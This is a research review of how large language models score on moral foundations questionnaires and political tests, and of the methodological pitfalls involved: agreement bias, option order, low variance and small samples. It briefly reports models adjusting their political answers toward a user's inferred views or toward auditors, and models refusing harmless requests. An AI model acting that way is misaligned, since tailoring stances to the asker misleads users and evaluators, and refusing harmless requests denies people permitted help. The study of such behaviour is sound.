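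Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with human political groups. They put each MFQ question to a model 50 times, kept the most common answer, and measured how far the resulting profile was from each group's average:

distance = sum over the five foundations of |model's score − group's score|

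The model DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the conservatives, 1.48 from the moderates and 4.03 from the liberals in the first of the 2009 studies. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives (0.90) and almost as close to Korean moderates (0.93). DaVinci3, whose training probably included human feedback, was about equally close to moderate and liberal Koreans. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training text had a slightly conservative slant and that human feedback may have corrected it.

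A weak model may produce a conservative-looking profile only because it responds little to what the items are about. Among the human groups, conservatives score the five foundations most evenly, so any respondent that barely distinguishes between the foundations will land near them. Someone who answered 3 to every item without reading it would be 1.26 points from the 2011 conservative average given earlier, 3.43 from the moderate average and 5.59 from the liberal average. DaVinci2's scores were not that even, since care and fairness came out highest, but they were closer together than a liberal's.

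Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether moral instructions changed DaVinci2's behaviour, but did not ask about political issues. They had the model talk to a charity worker who asked for a donation of between $10 and $250. For each foundation, they used the instruction that had most raised its score relative to the others.

| Instruction to the model | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Would sacrifice yourself for your country (loyalty) | $145 |
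| Some people are more important than others (purity) | $112 |
| Rich and poor should be treated with equity (fairness) | $108 |
| Believe in traditional roles (authority) | $98 |
| Politically liberal | $96 |
| None | $93 |
| Do not like to cause harm (care) | $88 |
| Politically moderate | $79 |
| Politically conservative | $24 |

All three instructions to value a binding foundation (loyalty, authority or purity) raised the average donation, while the conservative label cut it by about three quarters. If the label worked by making the model value those foundations, it should have raised donations too. It seems to have worked some other way, possibly by prompting a caricature of conservatives. When DaVinci2 was told to be conservative, it gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do, and its moral profile moved further from theirs (the distance rose from 1.23 to 2.44).

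The experiment was small, with 20 conversations per instruction, and results varied a good deal within some conditions. The instructions also represent the foundations imperfectly. The purity instruction is really about hierarchy, and one about self-sacrifice might well encourage giving regardless of its effect on loyalty.

### What agreeing with everything does to the scores

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines acquiescence as the tendency to endorse a statement regardless of its content, and cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in people. The MFQ offers little protection against it because none of the 30 scored items is reverse-scored. A respondent who tends to agree with statements, or to rate things as relevant, will therefore score higher on all five foundations.

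If this tendency adds the same amount to every foundation's score, it cancels out in the moral gap. Researchers can correct the five scores individually by subtracting the respondent's average across all five from each one. The corrected scores measure how much weight the respondent gives each foundation relative to the other four.

Results for a small version of Google's Gemma 4 show how much this can change the interpretation. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared the model with 1,282 Norwegians. Each foundation score is the sum of six answers from 1 to 6, so it ranges from 6 to 36. The right-hand columns subtract the average across foundations, which is 28.1 for the model and 23.5 for the Norwegian means.

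| Foundation | Gemma 4 | Norwegians | Gemma 4, relative | Norwegians, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 26.7 | +6.6 | +3.2 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 27.0 | +6.6 | +3.5 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 21.6 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 22.0 | −6.0 | −1.5 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 20.0 | −3.4 | −3.5 |

Gemma 4's raw scores are higher than the Norwegians' on all five foundations, though only slightly on authority. A researcher who looked only at the raw binding scores could report that the model leans conservative. On the relative scores, it is well below the Norwegians on loyalty and authority, about level on purity, and further above them on care and fairness. Its moral gap is about 1.8 points per item, compared with 0.9 for the Norwegians.

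The corrected scores are relative and must sum to zero, so a model with very high care scores will have a low relative score on another foundation, such as loyalty, even if it endorses that foundation strongly. Gemma 4's care and fairness scores are also close to the maximum of 36, so a tendency to agree can't raise them as much as it can raise the binding scores. The relative scores describe the model's priorities among the foundations and don't show that it endorses loyalty less than a Norwegian does.

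Subtraction also cannot correct the scores of a model that answers without regard to the questions. Three of the six models in the Norwegian study failed a check based on the MFQ's two catch items. One of them, a small Qwen model, answered 5 to most items whatever they were about. All three had average scores close to the human ones, so without the check they would have seemed the most human-like models in the study. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99% chance of passing with the usual answer scale but only about 30% when Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbers so that 1 meant the most agreement. It apparently responded more to the digits than to their meaning.

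Stronger models seem less prone to such problems. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits yes-no bias into several components. With reasoning switched on, none of the components differed reliably from zero in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still had a clear bias on one.

### Moral profiles of newer models

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked them to rate how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. Agreement bias cannot explain this pattern in the raw scores, because a model that simply rated everything as very wrong would have scored above people on every foundation.

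Loyalty showed the largest difference. Kirgis suggests that many of the loyalty cases set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year. If he is right, the low loyalty scores reflect a rule about truthfulness more than a liberal outlook. Larger and more capable models generally scored further below the human averages on loyalty and authority, and further above them on care and fairness. This also fits the idea that early models looked conservative partly because they distinguished poorly between items.

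MFQ results for models of 2026 generally put care and fairness above the other three foundations. Shao, Tao and colleagues (April 2026) found this order in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, where they gave the questionnaire to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in English and in Chinese. Most of the models also scored low on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups that tends to go with right-wing politics in people. The study included no questions on political issues, so this is its closest measure of the models' politics.

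The scores are less reliable than this agreement suggests. Even after up to five attempts per item, 15% of MFQ answers were missing, including 27% for loyalty and 22% for purity, and Shao and colleagues averaged the answers that remained. The missing loyalty answers may well come from the items most directly about attachment to a group, such as pride in one's country's history, since a chatbot has no country. MFQ scores also changed more than those of the other six questionnaires in the study when the researchers reworded the instructions. In Chinese, the same models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity and lower on fairness, which narrows the moral gap.

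Models rank the foundations differently again when they choose between concrete acts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of acts and converted the choices into Elo ratings. Acts involving authority had the highest average rating (1019), care came fourth (994) and purity last (972). The 47-point gap between first and last means that the higher-rated act would be chosen about 57% of the time, so the foundation an act belonged to hardly affected the choice. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that, among people, liberals and conservatives differ much more over MFQ principles than over particular acts. The liberal profile of current models may likewise be clearest in how they rate general principles.

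### How researchers measure a model's politics

The most common political measure is the Political Compass Test, an online test of 62 statements. Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

Models consistently fall in the same political quadrant. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) places every model it examined on the economic left and the socially libertarian side. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) scored six models on the 62 statements, using a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The averages ranged from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-5 at about −1.1.

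The test overlaps with the MFQ. One of the test's statements is that pride in one's country of birth is foolish because nobody chooses it, nearly the opposite of the MFQ's loyalty item about pride in one's country's history. A model that answers both consistently will show a small link between its moral scores and its political position because of the wording alone.

A more serious complaint, made by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, is that forced answers are unstable. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites them for the view that much questionnaire research on language models has poor methods, but argues that the left lean must be real because so many studies find it. That agreement is weak evidence if the studies share the same flaw.

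Better evidence comes from studies that didn't force a choice. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Hall, Westwood and Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used a language model to rate policy recommendations written by other models, and found that every conversational model's recommendations were mostly left-leaning. Models without chatbot training also leaned left, though usually less. The average left lean is therefore probably real, even if the exact score on any one test is unreliable.

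Individual answers still depend on the wording. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One condition kept the question the same and changed only the loaded terms, for example "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This moved nearly every model, with an average shift of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, but most answers stayed on the same side. The side a model supported reversed in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

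In a second condition, the questions contained assumptions that favoured one side, and the average shift grew to 1.14 points. Agreement bias may account for part of this. For example, a model might answer 4 ("agree") both to a statement for immigration and to one against it. The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, which produces a 2-point shift even though the model has taken no position. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore treat the multiple-choice result as a difference in agreement rather than a clear change in policy stance.

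Models in the same study also adjusted to the user, moving left when a short biography described a liberal and right when it described a conservative. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs* found that rightward shifts outweighed leftward ones by a factor of eight, and that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for a conservative Republican user (r = 0.80). The paper attributes this to default answers already being adapted to the sort of person who usually runs such tests. This is possible, but the correlation is based on six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

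### Seven models on both kinds of measure

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) put both moral and political questions to seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 (Meta AI), DeepSeek R1, Perplexity's Sonar Large and a Mistral model.

They did not use the MFQ for the moral part. They gave each model a short description of the five foundations, then asked it to rank them by importance in its "ethical logic" and to divide 100% among them. For the political part they used 12 existing scales. These include a ten-item ideology index from the Pew Research Center, self-placement from liberal to conservative, party identification, and scales of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance. Each model reported its own total on each scale, along with its guess at a typical American's total. The researchers turned the differences into one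 number:

lean = average over the 12 scales of (model's score − guessed American score) / range of the scale

On average, the models scored to the left of their guesses by 13% of the range. The table shows political lean beside moral ranking. All seven models ranked care first and fairness second, so their rankings can differ only in the order of the other three foundations.

| Model | Order of the binding foundations | Political lean |
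|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | purity, loyalty, authority | strongly left (34%) |
| Perplexity | purity, authority, loyalty | strongly left |
| DeepSeek | loyalty, authority, purity | moderately left (15%) |
| Claude | loyalty, authority, purity | moderately left |
| Mistral | loyalty, authority, purity | slightly left |
| Meta AI | purity, loyalty, authority | slightly left |
| Gemini | purity, loyalty, authority | none measurable |

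Neuman and colleagues compared the models' moral and political results and report no correlation between them. The rankings could hardly have produced one. Every model ranked care first and fairness second, so the ranks of these individualizing foundations couldn't vary with political position. The rest of the ranking doesn't correspond to politics either, since GPT-4o, Meta AI and Gemini gave identical orders but range from the strongest left lean to none.

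It is also doubtful that these rankings are liberal. In the 2011 averages, conservatives too rate care first and fairness second. Liberals and conservatives differ in how far they rate those two above the rest, which a ranking doesn't show. The percentages would be more informative, and GPT-4o did write that typical Americans give the binding foundations more attention than it does. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek ranked the foundations in exactly the order the researchers' description lists them, and Neuman and colleagues don't mention shuffling the list.

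The political score also has weaknesses. It averages issue stances with scales that measure something else, such as Machiavellianism and empathy towards other ethnic groups. The models also scored their own answers and had to reverse the scores for some items. Neuman and colleagues therefore added seven direct questions on abortion, immigration, guns, health care, welfare, taxes on the wealthy and America's role in the world. The models chose the liberal option with few exceptions. These answers are the paper's best evidence that models which put care and fairness first also take left-leaning positions on issues, though they show only that both tendencies are common.

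To find out where the lean comes from, Neuman and colleagues also compared a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text, with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version was 11% more liberal across the 12 scales, and the researchers conclude that instruction training adds to the lean.

The comparison between the base and trained models may mainly show that instruction training reduced indiscriminate agreement. On the authoritarianism scale, where agreement always counts as right-wing, the base model scored 68 out of a possible 72, close to complete agreement with every item. The trained model scored 40, the same as neutral answers to all eight items would give. The base model also strongly agreed with all five items on sexism. Yet it got the most liberal score possible on the Pew index, which offers two opposing statements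 per item. The liberal statement always comes second in the printed version of that index, so always picking the second option would produce this result. Across all the scales, the trained model was on average 11% more liberal than the base model, but without the sexism and authoritarianism scales it was about 1% more conservative.

Neuman and colleagues trace the ranking of care and fairness to the training text, human feedback, academic ethics and the avoidance of controversial answers. A companion paper, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, suggests more cautiously that the ranking may come from safety training, from the prominence of universal moral arguments in public text, or from both. Safety training would fit the separate-training explanation.

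### Values and positions in role-play

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to measure models' values without a questionnaire. They put eight models through 20 role-played political situations, such as a campaign to raise the minimum wage. Each situation had four stages that pressed the model to weigh loyalties, name what was not negotiable and accept a sacrifice. Three judge models then scored the responses from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of which the researchers classed as liberal and five as conservative. Two of the judges were also among the eight models tested.

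The paper's text reports averages of 16.4 for the liberal traits and 9.34 for the conservative ones, but the individual trait scores it lists average about 14.1 and 10.9. This reduces the difference from 7 points to about 3. The liberal traits average higher either way, and deference to authority has the lowest score of any trait, at a little over 6.

Some of the classification is questionable, because "nuanced pragmatism" counts as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative, so a model that often hedges scores further left. Leaving out both traits doesn't reduce the difference, however. The judges' scoring is a bigger concern, because they gave an average of 15.5 to a response written to be balanced, on the overall scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The seven left-leaning models average about 22 in the trait-by-trait results, so much of their apparent lean could come from where the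 judges put the centre.

Grok-4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, with an overall score on the right throughout the paper, though the figure varies between −8 and −23. Among people, conservatives score higher on authority than liberals, but Grok's score for deference to authority was 5.6, below the average of the eight models. It also had the highest score for individual responsibility and the lowest for egalitarianism. This pattern resembles that of the libertarians in the 2011 data, who scored even lower on authority than the liberals did.

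The overall political score is a weighted sum of the ten traits, so these results can't show that values and politics are related. The positions that models took on particular issues make a fairer comparison. The judges gave Claude and GPT almost the same scores for egalitarianism (15.9 and 15.8) and collective responsibility (15.6 and 15.3), but GPT supported a minimum wage of $25 and Claude opposed it. DeepSeek, with similar scores on both traits, opposed a carbon tax that GPT supported. No model clearly favoured teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Each topic had only one scenario, so a single position may not be stable. Still, the models' scores on these two traits don't explain their disagreements over the minimum wage and the carbon tax.

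## Whether moral scores and politics vary together across models and repeated runs

To measure a correlation, researchers need many pairs of moral and political scores, which they can collect by running one model many times or by testing many models. Neither approach has yet shown a link between moral foundations and political positions like the one seen in people, but the studies so far were unlikely to detect one. Repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, and studies that compare models have been small or have left out politics.

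### A thousand runs of GPT-3.5

Park and colleagues treated runs of one model as survey respondents. They repeated 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. One was the 2009 survey of relevance ratings, in which respondents place themselves on the seven-point political scale before they rate the moral items. Each of the 1,030 runs was a separate request at the model's default level of randomness. They planned to compare the moral scores of liberal and conservative runs, as Many Labs 2 had done with people.

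Moral scores and politics couldn't vary together across the runs as they do in people, because there were no liberal runs. The model chose "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of the 1,030 runs (99.6%) and the moderate option in the other four. By contrast, the nearly 7,000 people in Many Labs 2 were 38% liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the political options, so that "strongly liberal" came last, and 1,023 of 1,030 runs (99.3%) chose it. The model was almost always picking the last option on the list. The first version alone, with more than a thousand answers, would have made the model look very conservative, and running it more times would not have exposed the mistake.

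The paper calls this kind of uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers a question of opinion as people would answer 2 + 2. It appeared in six of the 14 studies. Most of the uniform answers persisted when the order of the options changed, but the political one was caused by the original order.

Reversing the options also created an unplanned experiment, because their order effectively assigned each run a political label while the moral items that followed stayed the same. The table compares the two sets of runs with the human liberals and conservatives from the 2011 data. The differences are liberal minus conservative.

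| | "Liberal" runs | "Conservative" runs | Difference | Difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 | 3.84 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | −0.14 | −0.97 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 0.02 | −0.93 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 3.07 | −0.19 | −1.44 |
| Moral gap | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 1.64 |

Runs at opposite ends of the political scale differed in moral gap by only 0.23 points, about a seventh of the human difference. The "liberal" runs had almost the same gap as human moderates (1.39).

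Four of the five foundations moved in the human direction, but authority didn't move. If we pool the two sets of runs and calculate correlations from the reported means and standard deviations, conservatism correlates at −0.19 with care, −0.14 with fairness, 0.08 with loyalty, −0.02 with authority and 0.09 with purity. The figure for care is close to the human one. The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) predict politics best in people but barely predict it here.

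Park and colleagues describe the small shift as arguably "post hoc rationalisation", in which the model gives a political label and then answers later questions in a way that fits it. They don't find this surprising, since the model learned to predict which words are likely to come next. Once "strongly liberal" is in the text, a high rating for care becomes slightly more likely. This fits the learned-association explanation, with the label influencing the moral scores. It provides little evidence about whether moral scores influence the label, because the political question came first and the model chose its answer by the option's position in the list.

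The paper also concludes that GPT-3.5 has right-leaning moral foundations, even in the runs where it chose "strongly liberal". One of the paper's three measures sums the differences over the five foundations. By that measure, the scores from those runs were closer to human conservatives' scores (2.92 points away) than to moderates' (3.15) or liberals' (3.34). By the other two measures, they were closest to moderates' scores, then conservatives'.

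Much of this seems to come from high ratings overall. The "liberal" runs averaged 3.34 across the five foundations, compared with 3.13 for human conservatives and 2.67 for human liberals. If we subtract each group's average to correct for agreement bias, the "liberal" runs are closest to moderates (2.0 points away), followed by conservatives (2.7) and liberals (3.2). The "conservative" runs are about equally close to conservatives and moderates. A moderate profile with an unusually high authority score describes the results better than a right-leaning one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the lean may be specific to their prompt.

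### Why repeated runs make poor respondents

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) examined how the moral scores relate to one another. They collected 1,000 sets of MFQ-2 answers from GPT-3.5 and compared them with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. They calculated correlations for all 15 pairs of the six foundations, as well as partial correlations, which show how closely two foundations are related after removing what both share with the other four.

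Both sets of correlations differed substantially from the human ones. If a model's care and equality scores don't rise and fall together as they do in people, for example, their average may not measure anything coherent in the model. Abdurahman and colleagues take the result as a reason not to replace human participants with repeated queries to a model.

A correlation across repeated runs of one model is limited evidence about the model's values. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it assigns 95% to the answer "4", about 95% of runs will return a 4, so the spread across runs reflects only the probabilities the model assigned. Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeated runs to asking one participant the same question repeatedly, and correlations within one person may not match correlations between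 people.

The correlation across runs of an unchanged model also depends heavily on how researchers present the items. Many send each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The moral and political answers from one run are then separate random draws, and their correlation across runs should be close to zero whatever the model's values are. If all the items share one conversation, the answers can correlate, but partly because the model keeps its text consistent, as GPT-3.5 did after choosing a label.

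Low variation is another obstacle. In the MFQ-2 study, the variance of GPT-3.5's scores was 43 to 121 times smaller than the human variance, even at settings meant to maximize variety. Its standard deviation was therefore about one-seventh to one-eleventh of the human one.

Correlations shrink when one of the variables barely varies. Suppose moral scores and politics correlate at r in people, and a model's moral scores have only a fraction u of the human spread. If the slope relating the two stays the same, and so does the scatter in politics that morals don't explain, the correlation becomes:

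observed correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.5 and a fifth of the human spread (u = 0.2), the correlation would be 0.10 / 0.87, or about 0.11. With the spreads Abdurahman and colleagues found, it would be between 0.05 and 0.09. A correlation of 0.39, the human figure for authority, would fall to 0.08 at a fifth of the spread. A near-zero correlation across runs could therefore come from a model in which values affect politics as much as they do in people.

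The formula assumes that the variation in political answers that moral scores don't explain is as large in models as in people. If a model's political answers are also very stable, this variation shrinks too, and the correlation may not fall at all. A weak correlation can be interpreted only if researchers also report the spread of both measures.

Runs do not always vary so little. In Park and colleagues' results, the standard deviation among the "liberal" runs was 0.26 for fairness, compared with 0.67 among human liberals, but it was 0.88 for loyalty (0.94 in people) and 1.08 for purity (also 0.94 in people). The two teams used different questionnaires and probably different versions of GPT-3.5. Because the runs had nearly identical political labels, purity scores could hardly have varied with them, so the large spread on purity is not a sign of human-like diversity.

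### Moral scores across 21 models

Comparing models avoids some of these problems, because models differ in their training as well as by chance. Kirgis, who found from models' ratings of wrongdoing that most weight care and fairness more than Americans do, also tested how the foundations relate to one another across models. Six of the 21 models came from OpenAI, four each from Anthropic and Google, three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. For most of them, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. He then calculated each model's mean score for each foundation and ranked the models on it. A high rank correlation between two foundations means that models that rate violations of one as more wrong also tend to rate violations of the other as more wrong.

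The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) had the strongest correlations with each other, so they form a cluster across models as they do in people. Care and fairness did not form a cluster, since they correlated only weakly with each other, while care correlated strongly with purity and authority.

Among 1,282 people in Norwegian survey data from Andersen and Dichas, care and fairness correlated at 0.61 and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. The comparison is rough because these figures come from the MFQ, whereas Kirgis used short descriptions of acts. Still, a strong link between care and authority alongside a weak one between care and fairness clearly differs from the human pattern.

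Kirgis suggests that providers train all their models to avoid toxic output, whatever else the models value. A model with more of this training might condemn cruelty, disgusting acts and disrespect more harshly, but not cheating in an exam. This is plausible, and it would show separate training producing a correlation between moral scores. An overall tendency towards harsh ratings can't fully explain the pattern, since it would have linked care with fairness too. The finding also means that the individualizing half of the moral gap may combine two scores, care and fairness, that are only weakly related across models.

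Kirgis did not measure the models' political positions, so the study can't show whether a model with higher binding scores takes more conservative positions. Kirgis calls the models' profile liberal because of how moral foundations relate to politics in people, but that relation would need to be tested in models.

How well the models' moral scores match political scores from other studies depends on the political test, and the model versions also differ between studies. In Kirgis's data, models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI scored closer to the average American, while recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further away, mostly in the liberal direction. Meta fits the human pattern, since its models leaned only slightly left in the seven-model comparison by Neuman and colleagues and were the least left-leaning of six in an audit with the Political Compass Test. OpenAI's models also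 fit, as does xAI's Grok, the one right-leaning model in the role-play study by Khetan and Khetan. DeepSeek fits less well, because DeepSeek-R1 tied for furthest left in the audit. Google's fit depends on the test, since Gemini had no measurable lean in the seven-model comparison but its close relative tied with DeepSeek-R1 in the audit.

### How many models would be enough

A sample of 21 models is large for this literature but small for estimating a correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r with Fisher's transformation:

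z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is roughly 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of independent cases. For an observed correlation of 0.5, z is 0.55. With 12 models the standard error is 0.33, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.10 to 1.20. Converting back gives an interval for the true correlation of about −0.10 to 0.83. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

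| Independent models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 21 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

The correlations found in people are smaller than 0.5, so detecting them takes more models. A study needs about 50 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.39, the human figure for authority, and about 350 for a correlation of 0.15, the human figure for care. If limited spread among the models has reduced a correlation of 0.5 to 0.11, the study needs nearly 600.

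Models seem politically similar. On most of the political traits that Khetan and Khetan scored from 0 to 20, the standard deviation across their eight models was only 0.69 to 1.27. The exception was moral certainty, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Grok scored 17.87 on that trait and Claude scored 10.04. Because the other models differ so little, a single outlier like Grok can determine whether a correlation is positive or negative.

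These calculations also assume that the models are independent. Kirgis found that models from the same provider clustered together, and OpenAI's models formed a particularly clear group. At the extreme, if each provider's models all gave the same answers, his 21 models would count as only six independent ones, and the interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from −0.52 to 0.93. The actual interval is somewhere between the two rows of the table. Models from different companies may also be trained on the same text or on one another's output, which would further reduce the number of independent cases.

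A partial remedy is to repeat the analysis without each developer's models in turn and check whether the result changes. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using models from 17 developers. He asked every question 30 times and got 258,097 usable answers, but counted only the 25 models as separate cases because repeated runs of a model are not new models. Most of his results barely changed whichever developer he left out, but answers to a group of questions about wordiness were much less consistent with each other without OpenAI's four models. A correlation between moral and political scores could depend on one developer in the same way.

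### A shared way of answering questionnaires

Even a reliable correlation across many models might have nothing to do with morals or politics. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ and scales of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance. They reduced each model's answers to one score per questionnaire and looked for a principal component, a weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

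A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance. The questionnaires covered anxiety, empathy, personality, religion and other subjects, but 32 of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the component, and the median was 0.73. Two scores that each correlate with the component at 0.73, and otherwise have nothing in common, will correlate with each other at 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53, which is larger than any of the pooled human correlations between moral foundations and politics.

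To find out what the component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had people rate 300 of the items. Models at one end of the component were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and inner experience, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Six rated properties of the items together explained only 22% of the differences in how strongly items were associated with the component.

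Socially desirable answering is a particular problem for the moral gap, which cancels out a habit of agreeing with everything but not a habit of giving the answer that sounds best. The second habit would probably raise care and fairness scores more than obedience or chastity scores, and it would lower scores on authoritarianism and group dominance. It would therefore produce a human-like correlation between a large moral gap and left-leaning answers. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the correlation remains after they remove the component that socially desirable answering adds to both sets of scores.

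Models don't cluster neatly by company on this component. Scores across the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score. Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54) were even further apart. Two models from one company can therefore answer questionnaires very differently, so it isn't safe to treat a company's models as copies of each other.

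### Whether the scores predict what models do

A model can express a political position in its questionnaire answers, its advice or its policy recommendations. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether moral scores predict anything beyond questionnaires. They gave the MFQ and scales of sexism and racism to 17 models, mostly open ones from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then had 16 of the models give advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each related to one foundation.

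In an authority dilemma, for example, a boss has deliberately left some colleagues out of an event, and an employee asks whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts as upholding authority. GPT-4o classified which action each piece of advice supported, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time in a check of 100 answers. A model's score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice upheld that foundation.

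For all five foundations, the rank correlation between MFQ score and advice was either negative or weakly positive. Models with higher authority scores, for example, did not noticeably recommend more deference to authority. If a moral score doesn't predict advice on the same moral concern, it seems unlikely to predict advice on taxes or immigration.

The small sample limits this result, since with 16 models even an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. The models also gave similar advice, upholding authority in only 23% to 34% of the dilemmas. Some dilemmas represent their foundation loosely, such as a purity case about whether to confront a family friend over body odour, which has little to do with chastity or piety.

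Scores on the moral foundations and sexism questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Authority scores correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Fairness scores correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues did not test political leaning, so these correlations are their study's closest evidence of a human-like link between moral foundations and social attitudes.

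They say the correlations confirm the expected relationships, which seems too strong because both 95% intervals, calculated as above, include zero. They are roughly −0.06 to 0.75 for authority and −0.72 to 0.13 for fairness. The authority scale also contains the item that men and women have different roles in society, which is itself close to a statement of benevolent sexism.

The order of the answer options still matters in these newer models. When Jung and colleagues reversed it, models kept between 40% and 72% of their MFQ answers, with an average of 58%. Part of that instability is ordinary randomness, at least for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62% of its answers after the reversal, but only 67% when the researchers replaced a colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark. Llama 3.1 8B kept 40% after the reversal and 88% after the punctuation change, so the order itself had a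 large effect. If a model favours one end of the scale on both moral and political items, that alone can make the two scores correlate.

Models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour poorly even when the questions were written for chatbots rather than people. Contreras used 300 new questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and compared each model's answers with people's ratings of its replies to ordinary requests. Across the 25 models, the average correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The models' answers were very consistent from run to run, so randomness in the self-descriptions can't explain the result. The models' rankings on direct statements were also unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios (average correlation −0.07).

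Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges. For one trait, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but only at 0.18 with those of people who had read samples of the same replies. The difference was narrowly significant in a single test. Much of the research on models' politics, including the role-play study by Khetan and Khetan, also uses language models as judges. If moral questionnaire scores did correlate with political positions rated by a language model, researchers would need human ratings of the same answers to show that the link didn't just reflect the models' shared standard for how a good assistant sounds.

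## Models told to answer as a liberal or a conservative

Repeated runs of one model lack variation, but researchers can create it by telling the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative. The two sets of moral answers then usually differ in the same direction as those of real liberals and conservatives. The size of the difference depends heavily on the prompt, and models often misrepresent conservatives more than liberals.

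### Political identity and moral vocabulary

The first evidence came from Simmons (2023), in *Moral Mimicry*, who counted moral words in text that models had written. Each prompt described a situation, gave the model a liberal or conservative identity, and told it whether to treat the act as moral or immoral. The model then wrote about 50 words of justification. Simmons used 3,000 situations, and so 12,000 prompts, for each of four models: three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and Meta's OPT-30B. Three dictionaries that link words to moral foundations supplied the scores:

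share of a foundation = score for that foundation / total score for all five

effect = average share as a liberal − average share as a conservative

If the models follow the human pattern, the effect should be positive for care and fairness and negative for loyalty, authority and purity. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 effects, and 49 had the expected sign. The other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

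The count of 49 out of 60 overstates the evidence because the three dictionaries scored the same texts and the five shares always add up to 100%. A conservative text with a larger share of purity words therefore has a smaller share for at least one other foundation. Word counts also ignore context, which made the first count in the 2009 study of sermons misleading.

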